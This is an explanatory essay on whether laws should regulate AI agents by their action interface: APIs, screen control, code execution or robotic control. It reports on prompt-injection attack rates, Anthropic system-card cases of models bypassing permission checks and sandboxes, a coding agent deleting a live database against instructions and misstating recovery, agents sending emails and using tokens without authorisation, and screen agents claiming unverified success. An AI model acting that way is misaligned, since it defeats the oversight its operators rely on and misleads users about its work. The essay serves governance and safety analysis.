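# Should AI regulation distinguish agents by their action interface?

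## What an action interface is, and how a law could use it

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by planning steps and carrying them out itself, with varying degrees of human supervision. Agents already book travel, repair software, answer customers and file expense claims, and a few control robots. An agent's action interface is the means by which its decisions take effect. The agent may send commands to another program through an application programming interface (API), click and type on a screen as a person would, write and run code, or operate a machine.

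Legislators who want to put duties on the companies that build and use agents have to decide whether those duties should depend on the interface an agent uses. A statute could set one rule for agents that operate screens and another for agents that call APIs, or it could regulate the results of agents' actions regardless of interface. Lawmakers faced versions of this choice before AI agents, when they wrote rules for electronic signatures, automated trading, accessible websites, access to bank accounts and computer intrusion.

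### Agents and their four routes

People use the word "agent" loosely. According to *Lost in Definition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, companies apply the related term "agentic AI" to anything from a simple chat assistant to a system that starts actions on its own. Official definitions are narrower and mostly depend on whether a system can act. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, describes agent systems as capable of planning and of taking autonomous actions that affect real-world systems or environments. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a joint paper by Britain's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators, says a system without a language model can be an agent if it takes in data, makes decisions and carries out actions. It also says that looking things up does not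 by itself make a system an agent.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) describes how an agent works as a loop. At each step, the agent receives a partial observation of its environment, updates its memory, forms a plan and chooses an action from the tools it has. The environment then moves to a new state that depends on the action, and the agent receives feedback. The action interface is the link between the action and that new state. Apart from the data the agent reads along the way, nothing it remembers or plans affects anyone else until it acts through this interface, which is the main reason a lawmaker might focus on it.

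An API is a documented set of commands that one program offers to others. The agent picks a command and supplies the inputs. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that the agent can do only what the set contains. With screen control, the agent receives screenshots or a structured description of the page and returns clicks and keystrokes, so it can reach any button a person could. With code execution, the agent writes a program or a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) and a computer runs it. This lets the agent repeat steps and store results between them. With robotic control, the agent sends commands to a machine that moves in the physical world.

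Other sources divide the routes differently. Arunkumar and colleagues count five, because they separate the simplified command lines built for programming agents from code in general. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which came from a 2025 workshop with about 140 experts, includes all four under other names. It also lists interactions with other agents and phone calls to people, through which an agent could persuade a clerk to make a payment without using any of the four routes.

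### One invoice, paid four ways

Suppose a bakery owes a flour mill €1,840 and tells its agent to pay. Through the bank's API, the agent sends a single structured message with the bakery's account, the mill's account number, the amount, a reference and a token, which is a string of characters proving that the bakery has authorised this software. The bank's server returns an acceptance or an error code. The bank can see that a program made the request and whose program it was. The bakery's owner sees nothing until the money leaves the account, unless the developer has added a notice or an approval step. The bank can easily refuse requests by revoking the token, capping the amount or limiting the number of calls, and it can do this for payments while leaving balance enquiries open.

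If the agent controls the screen instead, it logs in to the bank's website with the owner's credentials. It clicks the button for a new payment, types the account number and the amount, looks at the next screenshot and clicks to confirm. The owner can watch all of this and close the window partway through. The bank sees less, because its server receives roughly what a customer's browser would send. It may be unable to tell the agent from the owner unless the agent identifies itself or its behaviour reveals it. The bank can demand a one-time code from the owner's phone, but if it tries to block the agent, it is likely to block the customer too. Zhang and colleagues point out more generally that these pages were designed for people and that it is hard to enforce a security policy on automated clicks.

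With code execution, the agent writes a program that opens the folder of unpaid invoices, reads the account numbers and amounts, and produces a payment file for the bank. Whoever administers the bakery's computer can read the program and can block it by denying it access to the folder or the network. The bank sees only the finished file, which it can reject. The program may pay forty invoices in the same second, including the mill's, so a mistake in one line of code can repeat forty times.

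If the bakery still pays by cheque, the agent could use robotic control to pay the invoice. It sends movement commands to a robot arm, which lifts the paper invoice in front of a camera, feeds a pre-signed cheque into a printer and puts the cheque in an envelope. Anyone in the room can see the arm and press its emergency stop, but the arm can also crush a finger. The bank learns of the payment days later, when the mill presents the cheque, and can still decline to honour it.

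The mill gets its €1,840 whichever route the agent uses. The routes differ in who holds a record of the act and who had a chance to stop it. A working agent may well use more than one of them for a single invoice.

### What the interface is not

People also give the agent its orders through an interface, which is easy to confuse with the action interface. The DRCF paper distinguishes the outside world, where actions take effect, from the dashboard, app or voice assistant through which someone sets goals and supervises. How someone instructs an agent doesn't show how it acts. The bakery's owner might speak to an agent that pays by API, while a large company's server might start its agent by API and that agent might then click through a bank's website.

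Autonomy is also a separate scale. The British regulators describe five levels, from a "tool" that does only what someone asks in the moment to a still largely theoretical "autonomous actor" that manages resources with little help. An agent can make the same API call after the owner approves that payment or under a standing order to keep the suppliers happy. Sector is separate too, since a hospital can order drugs through the same kind of web form the bakery uses for flour.

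Capability is harder to separate from the interface, because for years agents were much worse at using screens than APIs, though that gap has narrowed a great deal. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) gave the same model the same operations either as API commands or as buttons on a screen, and tested it on four tasks, including finding a way through a simulated building and marking objects in a video. The scores never differed by more than four points out of a hundred, and the model scored higher with the screen on two tasks. The researchers built the software for the study, so the result is better evidence of the model's skill than of how well it would do on a cluttered commercial website. Still, an agent's interface is no longer a reliable guide to its competence.

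Agents also differ in permission, meaning what they may read and what they may change. NIST sorted examples of agents into a table by permission and by whether their surroundings are trustworthy, and the cells don't match the interfaces. An agent using one particular application in a trusted setting falls in the same cell whether it uses the application's screen or its API. Browser use and unrestricted computer use are both screen control, but they fall in two other cells.

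### Where a law can put the interface

The most drastic way a law can use an interface is as a scope trigger, where the interface decides whether a duty applies at all. California came close to this in 2026 with Senate Bill 1106, which would have written a definition of agentic AI into state law. The bill's June text covered only systems that could pursue multistep goals, carry out actions such as running code or making purchases, and leave their own or the user's network or shell. The definition would have been used only in a state risk analysis and, after a committee amendment, an inventory of systems that state agencies use. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 1106* (2026), still objected that other statutes would borrow the wording, which it called "neither simple nor broad". The July text made code execution and account access examples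 of acting in the world, but kept an exclusion for systems that only answer direct prompts and lack network or shell access. The bill stalled in committee on 13 August, according to the bill tracker GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026).

A law can also treat the interface as a detail within a wider duty. Senator Warner's office, in its summary of the *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a draft US bill, defines an agent by its ability to perceive, act and decide with minimal oversight, without specifying the interface it uses. Every agent the bill covers would owe its user a duty of loyalty and have to protect the user's data, and certain large online platforms would have to give agents secure access. Standards identified by NIST would cover the technical side of access, including how an agent proves its authority. Those standards could require different proof from an agent that calls an API than from one that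 operates a page, while the duty of loyalty stayed the same for both.

A statute can also leave out the interface and set a general test, and regulators or courts can then treat the interface as evidence when they apply it. Britain's Consumer Duty expects financial firms to show that they are acting to deliver good outcomes for customers, and the DRCF paper confirms that it already covers firms using agents. The test doesn't depend on whether an agent uses a screen or an API, but a regulator investigating a payment to the wrong account might well ask why the firm let its agent click through a web page when the bank offered an API with a spending limit.

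These uses have different results when a developer changes an agent's interface, for example by moving it from an API to a screen. If the interface is a scope trigger, the change can switch a duty on or off. If it is only a detail, the duty stays and the manner of complying changes. If it is evidence, a court or regulator gives the change whatever weight it thinks the facts deserve.

### Proxies and their errors

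Outdoor swimming pools often ban glass to prevent cut feet. Glass is a proxy for that harm, an easily observed feature that the rule uses in place of the harm itself. A lifeguard can enforce the ban at a glance, but couldn't do the same with a ban on "objects likely to leave dangerous fragments". However, the rule is over-inclusive, because it bans a thick jar of face cream that never leaves the bag, and under-inclusive, because it allows a china plate, which breaks into edges just as sharp.

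A law meant to prevent mistaken payments would have the same faults if it required human confirmation whenever an agent controls a screen. It would interrupt an agent renewing library books on screen but not one paying the mill €18,400 through an API. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, made this kind of complaint about the June text of SB 1106, calling elements such as the network criterion "technically underinclusive" or likely to become outdated. Under that text, an agent confined to a company's own systems could delete the company's records and still not count as agentic.

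An imperfect proxy can be a better rule than a direct test that is too burdensome to apply. The California committee wanted a definition that businesses and courts could use without studying how a system works inside. The route an agent took is often easier to establish than its degree of autonomy.

### The question, and the two camps

If two agents do the same thing in the same sector, with the same permissions and supervision, and differ only in their action interface, should a statute give the people responsible for them different duties? If so, should the interface affect what the law covers, or only how people comply with it?

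Supporters of regulating agents by interface start from where control over an agent lies. *Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that permissions and API boundaries govern what an agent does to the outside world, and that regulators who target its "reasoning" are regulating the wrong object. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that risks often appear when someone gives an agent new means of acting, which may have little to do with its declared purpose, and says regulators should look at tools, permissions and interfaces. Some data supports this focus. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, treats general-purpose tools such as a mouse click as those that most widen what an agent can do. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports that three quarters of 67 catalogued agents specialised in computer use or software engineering, and concludes that governance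 should concentrate there. None of these works proposes a statute with four interface categories, so they support the premise that control lies at the interface more firmly than the conclusion that a law should classify agents by it.

The other camp wants the law to apply based on a system's effects. The California committee says a durable definition covers "what a system does, rather than how it does it", because a narrower one may miss a system that raises the same concerns by different means. One precedent is the US electronic signature law of 2000, which Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) cites. Its definition of an "electronic agent" covers any automated means and seems broad enough to include today's agents. The EU's AI Act has no category for agents, which *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls a deliberate choice, and British regulators hold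 that existing duties already cover agents. This camp can also cite Aggarwal and Welleck, whose agent moved through simulated rooms with a mouse and keyboard, blurring the line between operating a screen and acting in a space. They would add that a payment to the wrong account harms the bakery equally whether the agent made it with clicks or with a software call.

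## How APIs, screens and code change errors, attacks and control

Even when a click and an API call cause the same harm, a legislator might want to treat them differently if agents that click misdirect payments more often, are easier for outsiders to manipulate, or are harder for their owners to stop. A law that uses the interface as a proxy for risk makes sense only if at least one of these is true, and preferably remains true for longer than one generation of models.

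A fair test would give one model the same task, permissions and safeguards on two interfaces. If the test involved an attack, the attacker would also have to be equally good at attacking both interfaces and get the same number of tries on each. Most published comparisons don't meet all of these conditions, usually because the tasks differ or the coding agent and browser agent had different powers from the start.

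### What people can limit, record and undo

An API's operator can cap payment amounts, as the bank could with the bakery's token, and can also restrict payments to suppliers on a list. The operator's server checks every request against these limits before acting on it, so they apply however badly the agent has reasoned. The company using the agent can add its own controls. Arunkumar and colleagues point to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting agents to tools, as a place where companies can put a list of permitted tools and an audit log.

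*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a gap in limits of this kind, which usually apply to one action at a time. An agent allowed to read the customer database and send email can email the database to a stranger, though neither permission looks wrong on its own. The paper proposes a checker outside the agent that would receive the agent's identity, its steps so far, its proposed next step and the current state of the organisation, and return the probability that the next step breaks a rule. The paper is conceptual and has no experiments. The gap exists with every interface, but such a checker would probably be easiest to use with an API, where each step arrives with a name and labelled inputs.

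An API's log is short and readable. It records which token sent each command, with what inputs, and whether the server accepted it. It doesn't always record what kind of program made the call, since the token could belong to an AI agent, a fixed script or an app passing on a customer's tap. Revoking the token doesn't undo calls the server has already accepted. Undoing them depends on whether the API has a command that reverses them. A calendar API can usually delete a meeting it created, but a payment API may have no way to recover money it sent.

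The typical mistake with an API is a correctly formatted request with the wrong contents, such as another mill's account number, and the server may carry it out in a fraction of a second. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agent research, notes that an API can expose high-impact operations directly. One command can delete an account, while on a website the user might have to get past two warning pages first.

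Permissions for screen control are much less precise. When a customer logs in to a website, an agent using that session gets all of the customer's rights. The customer may be able to create a second login with fewer rights, and the developer can restrict which sites the agent visits. The developer can also check each click before it happens, but the checker may have to work out from a screenshot what the click will do. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes another weakness. Browsers normally stop one website from reading a user's data on another, but an agent logged in to both can carry information across, just as the user could.

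The agent's developer can keep a fuller record than the website, which may not know that an agent visited. But a list of clicks means little without screenshots, because a click 400 pixels from the left could be on "Cancel" or "Confirm", and the screenshots contain whatever private information was on the page. Screens also have some advantages for control. An agent that clicks through pages is often slow enough for a watching owner to interrupt, and it encounters the confirmation pages, cancellation windows and recycle bins that designers added to guard against human mistakes. How much these help varies from screen to screen. In a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, Wu and Yang treat web, phone and desktop agents as separate kinds, partly because they differ in how much the agent can observe and in the risk of side effects.

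When an agent executes code, the computer running the program determines what the program can do. Developers often restrict this with a sandbox, an environment sealed off from everything else. A program in a tight sandbox may be able to do less than any browser agent, but one with an administrator's password can do nearly anything. Code execution poses a particular difficulty because an agent that can write code can make tools that nobody gave it. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that has a monitored tool for sending email and writes its own function to send email directly. They wrote in March 2026 that most agents in companies did not have unrestricted code execution.

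Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, provides some evidence that agents get around their limits in practice. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model. While monitoring use inside the company, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around broken permission checks, and very rare ones in which it started helper agents with the checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it.

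Code execution can leave an unusually complete record, because a reviewer can read the program and run it again on test data. Version control, which stores earlier copies of files, lets a developer undo edits quickly, but it won't restore a deleted database or recall an email. An administrator can stop a running program, but a short one may finish before anyone has read it. A service such as a bank receives an ordinary API request if the program calls its API, and something like an ordinary website visit if the program drives a browser.

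### Success and failure on comparable tasks

Aggarwal and Welleck's comparison, which came closest to a fair test of competence, found little difference between API and screen. The API's largest lead, 67.4 to 63.4, came on a task in which the agent asks a guide for directions. These scores measure how well the agent did the task, not how much damage an unsuccessful agent would do along the way, which would matter more to a legislator.

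Older results are mixed. A screen-operating agent that OpenAI previewed in 2025 completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of desktop work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recounts that OpenAI called this insufficiently reliable for such work. In *MCPWorld* (2025), however, agents with only MCP tools completed 53.23% of tasks, against 70.65% for agents with only the screen and 75.12% for agents with both. As tasks became more complex, the tools-only success rate fell by 23% and the screen-only rate by 55%, so the screen's overall lead may not hold for long, complicated jobs. These results also partly depend on the tools provided, since a task may need a command that the tools lack.

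Agents that type commands into a terminal, a form of code execution, have also beaten screen agents, though not in fair comparisons. *CUAWright* (2026) analysed 105 tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted in a newer version of OSWorld. The model fully completed 10 of the 30 tasks it handled entirely through the terminal (33%), and 19 of the 75 in which it also sent mouse or keyboard input (25%). Tasks that need a mouse, such as dragging the pieces of a puzzle, may be harder. With so few tasks, the eight-point gap could also easily be due to chance.

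*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) found a much larger gap on 45 phone tasks. All three command-line agents beat all three screen agents, by 27 to 47 points on average, and needed about half as many steps. But the researchers chose tasks that suit the command line, and the two groups ran on different models. One command-line agent used GPT-5.3 Codex, a large commercial model, while the screen agents used models small enough to run on a single powerful computer. The study is more useful for understanding why the screen agents failed. None completed more than 11% of the tasks that involved several apps, and the researchers suggest that an agent that sees one screenshot at a time loses track of what it found in the previous app.

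*GUI vs. CLI* (2026) found that, across 440 tasks, screen agents often couldn't find the right menu or setting, went wrong partway through a series of dialogs, or declared success without checking the result. An agent paying the mill might click "Confirm" and report the invoice as paid when the bank had asked for another code. Other errors depend less on the interface. In *CUAWright*, GPT-5.6 Sol put the right content in the wrong place in 10.5% of tasks and relied on an unchecked assumption in about 5.8%.

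Replacing the model can greatly change an agent's behaviour under the same interface. Tenten, a digital agency, quotes results from OpenAI's internal safety evaluation of computer use, in which GPT-5.6 Sol showed unintended behaviour 22.0% of the time and the later GPT-6 Astra 2.4%. An automatic review feature reduced Sol's rate to 4.3%. OpenAI also says Astra is significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace tests. A law that put every screen-controlling agent in one risk class would treat these two models alike.

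### How often planted instructions mislead agents

Strangers can put instructions for an agent in the web pages, emails and documents it reads. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and the attack succeeds if the agent follows the instructions. The action interface is only part of the problem, because the instructions reach the agent through what it reads and the harm depends on what it can then do. For example, an agent could read a doctored invoice in a browser and pay it through an API, and it would be hard to say whether a browser agent or an API agent had failed.

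*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a large public competition to mislead AI agents. Participants succeeded in 4.82% of chats with agents that called tools, 3.13% with agents that controlled a computer's screen and 2.51% with coding agents. The confidence intervals don't overlap, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But some models were weaker on the screen than with tools, including Claude Opus 4.5 (1.1% against 0.6%) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2% against 8.9%). The scenarios also differed between settings, and the researchers suspect that the coding ones looked more like the models' safety training.

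Anthropic's September card has newer figures, based on attacks from competitions of this kind. The security firm Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios and tried them on Claude Fable 5.1. Given 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 4.1% of the time in desktop control, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool calling, which had been the most vulnerable setting overall in the competition. The coding figure is harder to interpret because a filter for dangerous material diverted roughly half of those runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

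Fixed lists of attacks can understate the danger from adaptive attackers, so Anthropic also used an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the test scenarios, with 200 tries at each. For browsers, Anthropic used attacks developed against an earlier Claude model, with 10 tries per scenario. The table shows the share of tries that succeeded against three models with the extra safeguards against injection switched off.

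| Model | Coding, earlier attacker | Coding, stronger attacker | Desktop screen | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 2.25% | 0.28% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 0.18% | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 0.07% | 2.64% |

The coding figures for Fable 5.1 are the least useful for comparing interfaces, because Opus 4.8 answered 95% of Fable 5.1's requests in the first coding test and about 64% in the second. No attack succeeded on a request that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Sonnet 5 is a better case because it answered all of its own requests in the first coding test. The earlier attacker succeeded less often against Sonnet 5 when the model was coding than when it was operating a desktop, but the stronger attacker's success rate on coding was almost nine times the desktop rate. Both coding tests used the same 40 scenarios, so the change came from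 the attacker. Even so, the comparison between interfaces isn't fair, because the desktop test used a different set of 14 scenarios and the stronger attacker was used only on code.

Safeguards also affected how often attacks succeeded. Filters that look for planted instructions in incoming content cut the stronger coding attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. In the browser test, Anthropic combined such filters with a check that blocks potentially dangerous actions, and no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in any of the 110 scenarios.

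The ranking of interfaces has also changed quickly. According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February 2026 system card, all 200 attack attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed. On a desktop, attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those figures might have led a legislator to draft a rule for screens. By September, attackers with 200 tries per scenario could mislead Opus 5 in only 1 of 14 desktop scenarios, while the stronger coding attacker succeeded in all 40 of its scenarios.

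Browser agents' resistance to attacks improved even faster between two successive models. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites a fall in attack success rate from 49.36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% for Sonnet 4.6 in one of Anthropic's browser tests. Attacks on coding products have also had high success rates. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) measured rates of 66.9% to 84.1% against Cursor, a popular coding editor, in its automatic mode.

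Results for the same model can come from different versions of a test. In July 2026, Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's September card gives 4.8% for the same model, after the benchmark had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

An attack's success also depends on the attacker's aim. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven browser agents on 1,024 tasks. Prepared attacks worked on between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks. When the attacker could revise them, with up to 64 attempts per task, the rate rose to 30.66% for Sonnet 5, 65.23% for GPT-5.5 and at least 78% for the other five. (Anthropic's own browser test, which used other attacks and fewer tries, found a weakness in Sonnet 5 in 2 of 110 scenarios.) Attackers succeeded much more often when they tried to corrupt an agent's answer than when they tried to make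 it change something. The two rates were 40.57% and 7.90% for Sonnet 5, and 81.43% and 28.52% for GPT-5.5. For a law on unauthorised payments or deletions, the second rate is the relevant one, and a single injection rate for "browser agents" would overstate that risk.

### A deleted database and the role of privilege

Products tend to bundle interfaces with privileges. A tool-calling agent may get a token for a few commands, a browser agent may get access to its user's logged-in accounts, and a coding agent may get a command line along with any passwords stored on the machine. If coding agents do more damage than tool-calling agents, some of the difference may come from the passwords rather than the interface. None of these injection tests kept the interface fixed and varied the agent's privileges, so they can't show how much, though real incidents give a rough indication.

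In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that he couldn't get the data back, but he recovered it with Replit's rollback feature. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, apologised and said the company had begun to introduce a system that automatically separates development databases from live ones.

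The agent acted by code execution, so a law on coding agents would have covered it. But if Replit had separated the databases, the same agent running the same commands would have wiped a practice copy. And if the agent had been operating the screen of a database administration page with the same rights, it could still have deleted the data by clicking "Delete" and confirming. The confirmation page might have given the agent or Lemkin another chance to stop, which is a modest advantage of screens. Lemkin's instruction was weak protection in either case because, as Kaptein and colleagues explain, telling an agent not to do something makes the action less likely, while removing its permission prevents it.

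Excess access also led to four break-ins described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An outside partner had built security tests for Claude models, with instructions saying that the models were in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration error had connected them to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The testers had intended the models to attack computers, but not to be able to reach any outside the test.

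*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* reports that Anthropic acknowledged Claude Opus 4.6 was "too eager" and had sent emails and used authentication tokens without authorisation during coding sessions. An agent can do this from a coding tool only if the tool lets it reach an email account or a token.

Some practical advice for companies is already based on an agent's actions and privileges. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends mandatory human approval for payments, credential use, data exports, access changes and destructive operations. That list works equally well for clicks, API calls and code. However, Kaptein and colleagues warn that a large group of agents can produce more approval requests than people can meaningfully review.

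The interface still affects how easily anyone can narrow an agent's privileges. Moving the bakery's agent from the bank's website to its API would reduce the damage a planted instruction could do if the bank issues tokens with payment limits, but would help little if the bank issues only tokens that allow every action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that agents use structured calls where the commands and authorisation are adequate and fall back on the screen where necessary, with the same policy and the same record of their actions in both cases.

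## Robots and the case for treating physical action separately

The results for APIs, screens and code do not give legislators a stable ranking of risk. Robotic control is a stronger candidate for its own category because a robot arm that swings too far can crush a bystander's hand, and a rollback feature cannot undo the injury.

Many of the people a software agent can harm already deal with its user. The bakery chose its agent, the bank accepted the bakery as a customer, and their contract can settle who bears the loss from a mistaken payment. A courier walking past the bakery's robot arm has no such contract. She also can't limit the arm's force or shut it off, whereas a bank could restrict an agent using its API or revoke its token. Money can only partly compensate her for a crushed hand, while the bank can repay the €1,840 loss in full.

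The contrast with digital action is imperfect. A leaked medical file can't be recalled and also harms someone who never agreed to the agent's involvement, while a robot that drops a plate does no serious harm. But a moving machine is an unusually good proxy for the risk of injury, because it is hard to disguise and an inspector can measure its speed and force without knowing what software controls it. Legislators have relied on this for decades in separate safety laws for machines and vehicles.

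### The EU's rules for machines

The European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. It defines machinery, roughly, as linked parts joined for a specific application, at least one of which moves, and powered by something other than direct human or animal effort. Industrial robots fit this definition, as do bread slicers and motorised pumps. An assembly that lacks only the software for its intended application also counts, so the law still covers a robot arm sold without its program. The definition doesn't depend on who or what gives the machine its commands.

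For most machines, the manufacturer carries out the conformity assessment itself. It assesses the risks, designs the machine to meet a list of essential health and safety requirements, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, also lists other procedures, including type-examination, in which an outside body examines a specimen of the machine.

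EU law requires outside assessment for six categories of machinery products, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Regulation on machinery products*. Four are conventional, such as vehicle servicing lifts. The other two are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in.

The reference to safety functions greatly narrows both categories. Suppose a language model decides which crate a warehouse robot fetches, while a conventional laser scanner stops the robot whenever a person comes near. The scanner performs the safety function and does not learn, so the language model probably wouldn't make outside assessment compulsory. If the manufacturer replaced the scanner with a vision system that had learned to recognise people, the answer would depend on the meaning of "self-evolving".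 Cristal Standards (2025) notes that the Regulation gives no explicit technical definition of the term. A vision system frozen before sale no longer evolves in the ordinary sense, but Cristal Standards warns that the term covers much more than many engineers would assume.

Machines with self-evolving behaviour are subject to further requirements. According to the farm machinery association CEMA, the manufacturer's risk assessment has to consider how the machine will behave after sale, particularly the space it will move in and the tasks it will perform. The machine also has to store data each time its safety software makes a decision.

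Software can itself be a safety component. A company that sells safety software separately therefore needs a declaration of conformity and the CE mark, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq (2023). A company that offers a general language model over the internet probably doesn't become a maker of safety components just because a customer connects the model to a robot. The customer, however, may take on the manufacturer's duties. The Regulation treats a business as the manufacturer if it modifies a machine, physically or digitally, in a way that the original maker didn't plan and that creates a hazard requiring new protective measures.

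The EU's AI Act would originally have added a second set of duties, because it listed machinery in Section A of Annex I, whose product laws apply alongside the Act's own requirements for high-risk AI. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery to Section B, where those technical requirements do not apply. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that, in principle, a manufacturer will no longer have to assess an AI safety component under one law and then the complete machine under the other. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write the relevant AI requirements into machinery law. Until then, the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements will apply, and manufacturers can use technical standards developed for the AI Act to show that they comply.

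KAN, a German body that works on safety standards, reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the move was contentious until late in the negotiations. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) describes the result as a clear shift towards sector-specific product safety law for industrial AI. The trade association techUK notes that medical devices and radio equipment stayed in Section A. The duties therefore depend on the product that contains the model. The same vision model could be subject to the AI Act's requirements directly in a surgical robot but only through machinery law in a packing robot.

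### Cars without a steering wheel

American vehicle law also attaches duties to a machine, but regulators wrote many of the rules assuming that a person would control it. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes and enforces. The braking standard for passenger cars requires a foot control, and the standard on mirrors is based on what a driver needs to see.

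Google asked NHTSA how these standards applied to a self-driving car with no steering wheel or pedals. The agency replied in 2016 that it would treat the self-driving system as the "driver" for several provisions. But the braking standard required a foot control, and NHTSA said it would have to amend that standard before such a car could comply.

Without an amendment, a manufacturer could apply for a temporary exemption, which typically covers no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA granted one to Nuro in 2020 for a small delivery vehicle that carried no people. The exemption let Nuro leave out the mirrors and windscreen that a human driver would need.

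NHTSA finally amended its crash protection standards in March 2022. The old text had used the driver's seat and the steering wheel as reference points for protecting people in the front. Under the amended text, if a vehicle has no manual controls, the seat where a driver would have sat gets the protection of a front passenger seat. Vehicles that never carry people no longer have to meet several of the standards for protecting occupants. The 2022 rule didn't change the standards on brakes and mirrors. In September 2025 NHTSA announced plans to revise others, including those on gear selection, windscreen wipers and lights. (Britain passed a separate Automated Vehicles Act in 2024.)

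Nobody doubted that a car without a steering wheel was a motor vehicle, or that its passengers needed crash protection. The problems came from clauses that named the pedals, mirrors and steering wheel a person would use to drive. A robot law could repeat the mistake if it limited only the commands an operator can enter at a control panel, because a language model in a data centre could send the same commands without using the panel.

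### Physical harm without a robot

In 2000 a former contractor on an Australian sewage system used a laptop and a radio to send false commands to its pumping stations. Around 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks and waterways. In December 2015 intruders took over operators' computers at Ukrainian electricity companies and clicked on the screens to open circuit breakers, which cut power to about 225,000 customers. People carried out both attacks, but an agent with the same access could send the same commands by mistake or because of a planted instruction.

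A statute with strict duties for robotic control and lighter ones for screen control would treat an agent that opened those breakers through a screen as low-risk. It would also apply the strict duties to the robot arm that posts the bakery's cheque, even if the arm were too weak to hurt anyone and the only danger was a payment to the wrong mill. A law that used a robotic interface as a proxy for physical effects would therefore be both under-inclusive and over-inclusive.

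Machinery law covers some of the missing cases, since a motorised pump is machinery even though it isn't a robot. But the law's duties mainly protect people near the machine. If an agent switches off a pump, a hospital can lose its water even though the pump has good guards and a working emergency stop.

The AI Act deals with this by sector. It classes an AI system as high-risk, whatever its interface, if the supplier intends it to be a safety component in running the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the Omnibus, the rules for these systems apply from 2 December 2027. Because the rules depend on intended purpose, they may not cover a general agent that an engineer has given access to a waterworks' control software to write maintenance reports.

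A broader trigger based on physical effects would need a limit, because almost every digital act eventually has some physical effect. When the bakery's agent orders flour, a person at the mill decides to send a lorry and another person drives it. Under a workable test, the trigger might apply only if the agent's command operates equipment without a further human decision and a wrong command could injure someone or interrupt an essential service. The flour order would fail that test, but the command to a pumping station would meet it whichever interface the agent used.

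### Language models that drive robots

Legislators could once assume that robots ran on specialised software while general-purpose models stayed on computers. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a November test in which general language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models ran in the kind of software developers use for coding agents. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model had five practice attempts, from which it could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

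OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra always succeeded at playing the melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. Household chores were much harder. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. These scores measure how well the models completed tasks in a simulation, so they are poor evidence of how often a real humanoid would hurt someone.

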